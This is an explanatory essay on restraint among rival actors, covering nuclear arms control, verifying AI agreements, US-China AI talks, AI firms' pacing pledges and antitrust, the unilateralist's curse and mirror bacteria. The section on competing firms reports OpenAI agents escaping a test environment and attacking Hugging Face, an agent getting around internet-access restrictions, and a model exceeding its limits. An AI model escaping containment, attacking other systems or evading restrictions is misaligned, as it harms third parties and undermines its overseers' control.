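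The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine overstates what the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. Many countries that could have built a bomb also had other reasons not to. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programmes.

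States that don't want nuclear weapons are more willing to sign a treaty against them, so their restraint after signing may not be due to the treaty. In a 2016 statistical study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this bias and still found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Such corrections may not remove all of the bias. But the treaty could plausibly have caused some of the restraint, because a government that would arm only if its neighbour did can wait when inspectors are monitoring the neighbour.

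### After New START

American and Russian limits on long-range nuclear weapons lasted, with some gaps, from 1972 until February 2026. The last treaty, New START, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same.

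New START expired without a successor. In November 2026, Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that their declaration set no deadline or format for the talks and did not commit them to a new treaty. China has resisted joining three-way negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. It may also have more to lose from inspections. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that monitoring is harder to reconcile with security when a nuclear force is small, and a state with few weapons takes a greater risk by revealing where they are.

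Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the 1985 declaration by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the original with preparing the way for the INF Treaty and for START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. But five nuclear powers, including Russia, had also repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and no treaty followed.

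The American Academy of Arts & Sciences holds that past agreements reduced the risk of nuclear war and limited competition. The INF Treaty made both sides destroy missiles they had already deployed. New START is harder to judge, because its limits were close to what both governments probably wanted anyway. If they keep roughly the same forces for years without the treaty, it mostly formalized limits they would have kept anyway. If they add many warheads, the treaty may have held them back, though the United States might also be responding to China's growing arsenal.

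### What inspectors could count in AI

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and nobody mistakes it for something civilian. Advanced AI has some features of both. It is software, but developing it takes large numbers of specialized chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

| What to check | What outsiders can see | What requires access | Secrets at risk |
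|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Roughly how many the factories make | Where each chip is now | Military and intelligence purchases |
| Data centres | Large buildings and their power supply | What the chips are doing | Security arrangements, customers' data |
| Training runs | Very little | The size and purpose of a run | The design of the AI and how it learns |

Chips and large data centres are therefore the closest thing to battleships. But a data centre used to train a dangerous system may look much like one used to answer customers' questions. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

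One way around this is to limit civilian use as well. Coe and Vaynman observe that the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles between the wars and used spies to check compliance, but the cost to the civilian economy might have been too high. Likewise, a limit on very large data centres, whatever their purpose, would be easier to check than a limit on dangerous training, but it would cost much more.

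Most proposals are instead designed to reveal only whether a state is complying, as the sensor at the missile factory did. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that chips could store occasional records of the system they are training. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips to check a developer's account of its work. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining security features in chips with separate monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that some of the technology has not yet been built or properly tested.

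No rival states have tried such a system on each other, so it is unclear whether the devices would withstand a government determined to defeat them. Inspectors would also need a complete register of chips, which smuggling makes harder to compile. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power, so a fixed limit on computing would gradually allow more capable systems. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would require more intrusive checks each time.

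### Why Washington and Beijing began with a hotline

Trump and Xi have so far agreed to much less than this. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they decided to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue existed and the two sides were setting up the channel. Sputnik International's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

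After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will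 work.

The understanding would be very hard to verify. An officer who approves every machine recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision, and satellites can't detect whether he thought about it. Both sides may keep to the understanding anyway, because few leaders want a machine to start a war, but then it would record a restraint that both already preferred.

Nothing announced by late November limits how capable an AI system the United States or China may build. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

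Incident hotlines are easier to agree on than limits because a state is no worse off if its rival stops answering than it was before the line existed. Neither side therefore needs inspectors, whereas a state that limits its AI may fall behind for good if its rival cheats. Both sides also gain from using a hotline, since neither wants a war over an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

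*The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, makes a similar case for narrow cooperation. The United States doesn't have to trust China or slow its own development to want help containing a cyber incident that could spread through shared software. Zhang and Du add that reporting a failure is risky because it can show attackers where the reporting side is vulnerable.

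A hotline also can't make a message believable. If AI agents from one country broke into another's power grid, the first government would call to say it was an accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. To prove its innocence, it might have to hand over records of how its systems work, which would bring back the trade-off between transparency and security. The two governments also have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call.

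### Could technology make promises checkable?

Satellites made agreements possible in 1972 that had been impossible in 1964. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks whether future technology could do the same on a much larger scale. He is concerned with an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming, which spread because farming societies could support more people and win more land, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers.

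Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong advantage for defence could each prevent such a future. He doesn't argue for any particular numbers, but if each had a 30 per cent chance of coming about once the ones before it had failed, the chance of all three failing would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 per cent. He considers two obstacles to coordination between rational rivals, private information and the difficulty of making binding promises. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off combines the two, since B hides information only because A can't commit to not exploiting it.

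Assadi suggests that advanced lie detection, if it is possible, might help states coordinate. An official could be tested on whether his country was keeping an agreement without having to reveal any locations. The test would work only if the official knew the truth, and a government that wanted to cheat could keep it from him.

Advanced AI might ease both problems. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether a state was complying, and then erase what it had learned. Assadi also imagines AI systems that enforce rules and whose goals never change, which could make a promise binding. If their goals drifted, he notes, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state. But an owner who can reset a system can also cancel the promise it enforces. Each rival would also have to trust whoever built the inspector, and the most capable builders would probably be the same companies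 and states it was supposed to police.

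## Restraint among competing firms

Premise 3, that nobody can compel the actors to hold back, is much weaker for firms than for great powers. A court can make a company pay for the harm it causes, an insurer can refuse to cover it, a regulator can shut it down, and customers can go elsewhere, all of which can change what the company gains by pressing ahead. But competitors that agree to produce less may be breaking the law, a restriction that governments don't face when they agree to build fewer missiles.

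### What makes cooperation pay

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think this is because regulators, courts and customers make carelessness expensive. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex system is, and developers and regulators may not be able to either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can't pay more in damages than it owns.

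Suppose delaying a product would cost a company worth $1 trillion $20 billion and lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point. On average, the delay would prevent $50 billion of harm. But the company can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so the delay would save it an average of only $10 billion, and it releases the product on schedule.

Askell and colleagues then ask when a company will be careful if it thinks its rival will be careful with probability p. In the notation used so far, it does better by cooperating if

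pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

This gives them five factors that favour cooperation:

- **High trust:** each company thinks the other is likely to cooperate (p is high).
- **Shared upside:** both gain a lot from mutual cooperation (R is high).
- **Low exposure:** a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much (S is not too low).
- **Low advantage:** a company that defects alone doesn't gain much (T is low).
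- **Shared downside:** mutual defection is bad for both (P is low).

Trust alone doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma unless something first brings T, the payoff for being careless when the rival is careful, below R, the payoff when both are careful. Suppose T and R start at Axelrod's values of 5 and 3, with P, the payoff when both are careless, at 1 and S, the payoff for being careful when the rival is careless, at 0. Suppose also that customers leave a careless developer whenever a careful one is available, which lowers T by 2.5 and raises S by 0.5. The game is then a stag hunt, and a company does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. If courts also make every careless developer pay 0.6, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does.

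AI developers have some reason to trust each other. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025, relaxing some safeguards for the tests. But testing a rival's public model reveals little about what the rival is training, and hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

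Exposure and advantage look less favorable to cooperation. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close, because a company that defects can then overtake the others. AI systems now help develop their successors, so a company that speeds up briefly might gain a lead that keeps growing. But a company that falls behind can copy some of the leader's work, and Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better than pioneers.

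The gains from mutual restraint are uncertain. Business customers want AI that stays within its instructions, but investors want growth. World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a Chinese-language commentary, notes that share prices fell sharply after AI leaders called in September 2026 for a slower pace. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above $1 trillion.

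Shared losses favour restraint more than any other factor. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, cited the attack as evidence that the whole industry's safeguards were insufficient. An accident at one company can therefore bring political trouble for its competitors too.

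### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear operators feared that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*.

Every American operator of nuclear plants joined INPO. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it. The public doesn't see the ratings, but Rees describes how INPO shared them at closed meetings of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face colleagues who knew about it. The operators' mutual insurer considered the ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also makes all reactor operators contribute if one plant's accident costs more than its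 own insurance covers.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO's inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that control room staff had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company replaced its top executives.

Askell and colleagues suggest that INPO succeeded because it had an agreement with the nuclear regulator, which could monitor the programme and impose real penalties. They contrast it with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's scheme, which had no such backing. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that Responsible Care's members were not improving faster than other chemical companies. But we can't tell how much of the improvement in nuclear safety was due to INPO, because the regulator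 also tightened its own rules after 1979.

AI developers are hostages of each other too, but they lack most of the other conditions. Federal regulators can't shut down an AI laboratory as easily as a reactor, and developers don't insure each other. INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run plant looked like. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to learn from a test how a model will behave outside it.

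Competition is another difference. Most nuclear operators were regional monopolies in 1979, so a plant that closed for repairs didn't lose its customers to a neighbour. Many plants later moved into competitive electricity markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that their safety did not get worse, so competition doesn't always erode safety. But a nuclear plant earns nothing while it is shut, which gives its owner a reason to avoid accidents, and no operator could take over the market by being first to build a more powerful reactor.

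### Promises to slow down

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 no longer requires a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise risked leaving Anthropic with S, the payoff for cooperating alone. The new promise protects Anthropic from that, but is weakest when two developers are level, which is when the models of racing predict the most danger. If two level companies both made this promise, neither would have to pause, even if both would rather pause together. A promise to pause if the other did would cover that case, but would be much closer to an agreement between competitors.

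In September 2026, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed three steps, which Holland & Knight summarizes:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each company gives outside experts lasting access to its systems and staff, much as banks house government inspectors.
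- **Coordination among democracies:** companies agree on common standards and limits. For example, a model that can break into software on its own would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer could continue. The limits might also cover computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
- **Global coordination:** the agreement extends to authoritarian countries, with inspections.

Amodei limited his own proposal. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he thinks democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that he wants to widen that lead by restricting chip sales. For a global agreement, he would require either strong verification or terms so narrow that breaking them would not give the violator an overwhelming military advantage. Such narrow terms would keep what Askell and colleagues call exposure low.

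According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. OpenAI also promised to embed evaluators. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, objected, and so did Meta. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a strong reason to fix their models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. President Trump refused to slow down, and World Journal reports that China dismissed the idea as a delaying tactic by American companies.

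On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable and that the head of Microsoft attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common testing method. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development, which may be why Meta and Nvidia could sign.

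### What the companies had done by December

| Commitment | Does it require rivals to agree? | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | Under way at Anthropic; OpenAI was finalizing contracts in October |
| Common limits on development | Yes | No public agreement |
| White House accord | No | Deadlines of 31 December and 31 January |

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside researchers access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

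Anthropic's choice of the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator is harder to defend. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

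The first dispute at OpenAI came before the contracts. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. An evaluator will learn much less from its access if employees fear losing their jobs for talking to it.

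The signatories of the accord met administration officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They set a deadline of 31 January for minimum standards and aimed to have their board committees review compliance by then. Two months after signing, they were still setting dates for most of what they had promised. A company would lose little by doing most of this alone, so compliance would be weak evidence that the companies can agree to slow down.

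### Why OpenAI stopped alone

OpenAI has held back more visibly than the accord requires. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused some training, slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. Part of the training pause lasted two weeks. In September it again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

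In a strict prisoner's dilemma, a company that cares only about its own payoff never pauses. Either OpenAI cared about more than its own gain, or pausing served its interests. David Sacks, who advises Trump on science and technology, believes pausing served its interests. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish unpredictable models. If so, it makes business sense to give up some power for reliability.

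The pauses fit this explanation fairly well. An agent that breaks into another company's network exposes OpenAI to lawsuits, damages its reputation and may threaten its own systems. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, suggests in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that companies are sometimes cautious because they are unsure of investors' support before a stock market listing. Shelving the release probably cost OpenAI more than the two-week pause, but it also had a commercial reason to do so, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

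If private costs explain the pauses, OpenAI wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma over these risks. It may still be in one over risks that fall mainly on other people, as most of the losses from the $5 trillion disaster above would. If a company with no recent scandal paused for a long time and lost customers as a result, that would be much better evidence that companies will hold back for the public's sake.

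### Is pacing a cartel?

Sacks also accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to form a cartel. He says the two have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like without an exemption from antitrust law. In his view, they want rules and evaluators that would burden competitors who aren't at the frontier. He also says METR is not independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

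The economic argument for this suspicion is strong. Suppose two leading companies each earn $60 billion a year and spend $40 billion of it on better models, mainly to keep customers from switching to the other. If both stop this spending, each saves $40 billion a year and keeps its customers, who go on paying for an old model. To outsiders, this would look the same as a pause for safety. A limit on computing power could also prevent a smaller company from catching up.

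Critics of monopoly who have little else in common with Sacks agree with him here. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs think the companies began coordinating months before September.

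Sacks's advice to "just do it" ignores the risk from competitors. If either company slows down alone, the other may take its customers, and Meta or a Chinese developer may overtake both. He also tells them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is to agree not to build it, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate on safety while they compete on everything else. A price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it, but it helps customers, so the law is right to stop companies from agreeing to end it. A race to cut safety tests, by contrast, can hurt customers and everyone else. A profit motive doesn't show that a pause is harmful. If companies earn more by pausing together, the payoff from mutual cooperation (R) is higher and the pause is easier to sustain, whether or not the danger is real.

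How easily companies could use an agreement as a cartel depends more on its terms than on the motives behind it. An agreement is hard to abuse in this way if any company may proceed once its model passes an independent safety test and the companies still set their prices separately. A fixed ceiling on development with no safety test is much easier to abuse.

American law makes a similar distinction, but it is less forgiving. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply restricting output, as illegal *per se*, whatever their justification. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering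 society's defence of its ban on competitive bidding, which was that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Other lawyers are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that the law protects restrictions that are part of a legitimate joint project. Bergmayer thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures that delayed releases as a side effect. INPO similarly inspected how operators ran their plants but never told them to produce less electricity.

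Competition law can also protect safety. Clubic notes that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. A blanket exemption for AI companies could also permit such agreements.

Without an exemption, each company may still legally slow down by itself and watch what the others do, because American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. The threat of retaliation could then sustain restraint without a contract, if each company can see what its rivals are training. But sharing that information directly could bring legal trouble. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), the acting head of the antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration. Even his approval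 wouldn't prevent private lawsuits, in which winning plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

Companies may also lobby together for a law. A legal limit would bind Meta as well as Anthropic, so nobody would need to trust a competitor's promise. But in September the administration chose what Trump called self-policing, and companies can't lawfully police one another's pace through an agreement that a court would treat as a cartel.

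## When one actor is enough

Lawsuits and lost customers can restrain a company because it wants to keep its money. But some people who could cause a catastrophe want something else, or don't believe they are taking a risk at all. The word "defector" can run together three kinds of actor:

- **The opportunist** knows that an action endangers others and takes it because he gains by it.
- **The honest misjudger** wants what is best for everyone and wrongly believes that the action is safe.
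- **The malicious actor** wants the harm.

Only the opportunist defects in the sense used so far, and incentives that stop him may not stop the others. Suppose an experiment is worth $1 million to a laboratory and has a 1 per cent chance of releasing a virus that would do $1 billion of damage. If the laboratory has to pay for any damage and can afford to, an opportunist expects to pay $10 million and cancels the experiment. A misjudger who puts the chance at one in a million expects to pay $1,000 and goes ahead. A malicious actor would do the experiment in order to cause the damage.

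| | Opportunist | Honest misjudger | Malicious actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Works if he can pay | Does little, since he expects no harm | Does little |
| Penalty for the act itself | Works if detection is likely | Often works | Works only if he fears punishment |
| Evidence of the danger | Does little, since he knows | May change his mind | May help him |

It can be hard to tell whether someone who ignores a call for restraint has misjudged the danger or is acting out of self-interest. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. Joliot may have misjudged the danger, wanted the credit, or both.

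### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 laboratories could each carry out a project that would in fact be disastrous. All of them want only the common good, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the project safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent.

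The risk that at least one laboratory makes this mistake would be 23 per cent with five laboratories and more than 99 per cent with 100. To bring the risk for 20 laboratories down to 5 per cent, each could make the mistake only about once in 390 times.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Here the most optimistic actor decides, and the more actors there are, the more optimistic that one is likely to be. One of their examples is the release of European rabbits in Australia. Many people could have done it, but it took only one. Thomas Austin released a few in 1859, thinking they could do little harm.

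The unilateralist's curse is stronger when opinions vary more widely. One model treats each actor's estimate as the true value of the project plus a random error. If the harm is three times the typical error (the standard deviation), there is only a 3 per cent chance that at least one of 20 actors will go ahead. The chance rises to 37 per cent if the harm is twice the typical error, and to 97 per cent if the two are equal. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that the problem is worse for rare disasters, because people have little data and their models disagree.

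Correlated judgement weakens the curse but makes the mistakes larger. If the 20 laboratories form four groups of five, and each group relies on a single assessment, the chance that at least one laboratory goes ahead falls from 64 to 19 per cent. If all 20 rely on the same assessment, the chance falls to 5 per cent, but if that assessment is wrong, all 20 make the same mistake and none objects.

The curse also works in reverse. When a project requires everyone's consent, any one actor can block it, which leads to too little action instead of too much. If all 20 states must ratify a good treaty and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 64 per cent of the time.

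### Deciding together

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a *principle of conformity*: someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They discuss several ways to do this.

- **Share evidence.** This may resolve the disagreement, but people often still disagree after seeing the same facts, and some evidence is too dangerous to circulate.
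- **Allow for your own optimism.** If you are the only one who would go ahead, everyone else has judged the project harmful. In one version of the model, an actor should therefore act only if the project looks better than harmless by 0.54 times the typical error when there are two actors, and by the whole typical error when there are four.
- **Defer to the group in action.** People can keep their own opinion but follow existing laws or a majority vote. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because only one judge would be left.

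Voting works best when the laboratories' errors are independent. A majority of the 20 laboratories would then wrongly approve the project less than once in a billion times. If they all rely on the same flawed study, the vote is no better than one laboratory's opinion.

It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among those able to carry out the project favours going ahead, because it leaves out people who decided years ago that it was too dangerous and never acquired the ability. It also leaves out everyone else the project could harm. National laws don't solve the problem either, because the country that views the project most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

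Institutions often deal with the unilateralist's curse already. Armstrong points out that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of testing will follow. He thinks the curse matters most for new or poorly regulated technologies, where nobody will check the decision later.

Nobody in the model is selfish, so ending selfishness would not reduce the risk. The curse is a coordination failure caused by ignorance. A binding joint decision would cut the risk from 64 per cent to 5 per cent or less, and perfect knowledge would cut it to zero.

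### Dissenters who were right

A norm of conformity would also stop some people who are right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access presumably thought a leak would do harm, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the norm might not have done more good than harm in the past, but argue that we may remember successful rebels better than failed ones, and that a vote open to outsiders might have supported Ellsberg.

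The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery. It argues that dissenters already risk punishment and lost funding, and that more pressure to conform would slow progress. It also claims that where real caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harm and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. Mirror bacteria, described below, are a counterexample to the last claim, because well-meaning scientists had public funding to work towards creating them.

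A narrower norm that applied only to actions nobody can undo, such as releasing an organism, would avoid much of the conflict. People would still be free to disagree and to report what their laboratory is doing. The norm would not have covered Semmelweis's advice, because doctors could have stopped washing their hands if he had been wrong. A whistleblower who reveals a dangerous project usually makes it easier to stop, and checks on AI agreements may depend on such people. Disclosure is harder to judge when the information itself is dangerous. In the late 1970s, for example, staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication.

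### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have sometimes decided together whether to go ahead with risky research. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One worry was that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The guidelines required stricter containment for riskier experiments, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

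The moratorium replaced many separate judgements with one, in line with the theory's recommendation. It also restrained opportunists, because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it, and publishing would have exposed anyone who broke the moratorium. Each scientist lost little by waiting, since the moratorium lasted only seven months and their rivals were waiting too.

None of this applied to the Soviet Union's germ weapons programme, which grew in the same years and depended on secrecy. We also can't credit Asilomar with preventing a disaster, because the experiments proved less dangerous than many had feared, and American authorities later relaxed the rules.

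### Mirror bacteria

The call not to create mirror bacteria asks for a permanent halt. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but living things mostly use only one form of each. Proteins, for instance, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Immune systems recognize molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might not digest it.

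In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems. Two of them write in Think Global Health that someone could build such bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The scientists recommended that authorities not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders not support it (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). They would let work on mirror molecules continue because it could lead to longer-lasting drugs.

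If the warning is right, some of the signatories had honestly misjudged the danger. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the signatories included recipients of a $3 million federal grant awarded in 2019 to build mirror cells. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that their own analysis persuaded them of the danger. These scientists had careers and money invested in building mirror cells, so their change of mind is good reason to think that shared evidence can persuade people.

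Others remain unconvinced. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says in MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026) that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports another scientist's criticism that the warning included too little about how the immune system and existing drugs might cope. These critics may be right, and they can hold these views without wanting anyone to make a mirror bacterium. But if the warning is correct, the scientists who still doubt it will tend to be the most optimistic ones, and the curse makes that group dangerous.

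The main developments since the warning have been promises and funding rules. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* (2025) reports that the Sloan Foundation, a major funder of science, said it would not support efforts to create mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) proposed an international code of conduct. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

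The American policy has large gaps. It encourages but does not require institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures, although refusing may cost them federal money later. It acknowledges that stopping all such research by American institutions would require a new law. It also generally permits purely computational research, including the design of new organisms. A scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated and finds a private donor could therefore continue.

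In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (RAND, 2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues say the United States should work with other scientific powers, especially China. The federal policy may make this harder, since it also bans funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern". If China is one of them, American agencies can't pay for joint laboratory work there.

They also recommend that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. Such a promise could be reckless in a weapons race, but a country's own mirror bacteria would not protect it from anyone else's. For a government that accepts the warning, the game is close to harmony, and developing mirror life in retaliation would only add to the danger.

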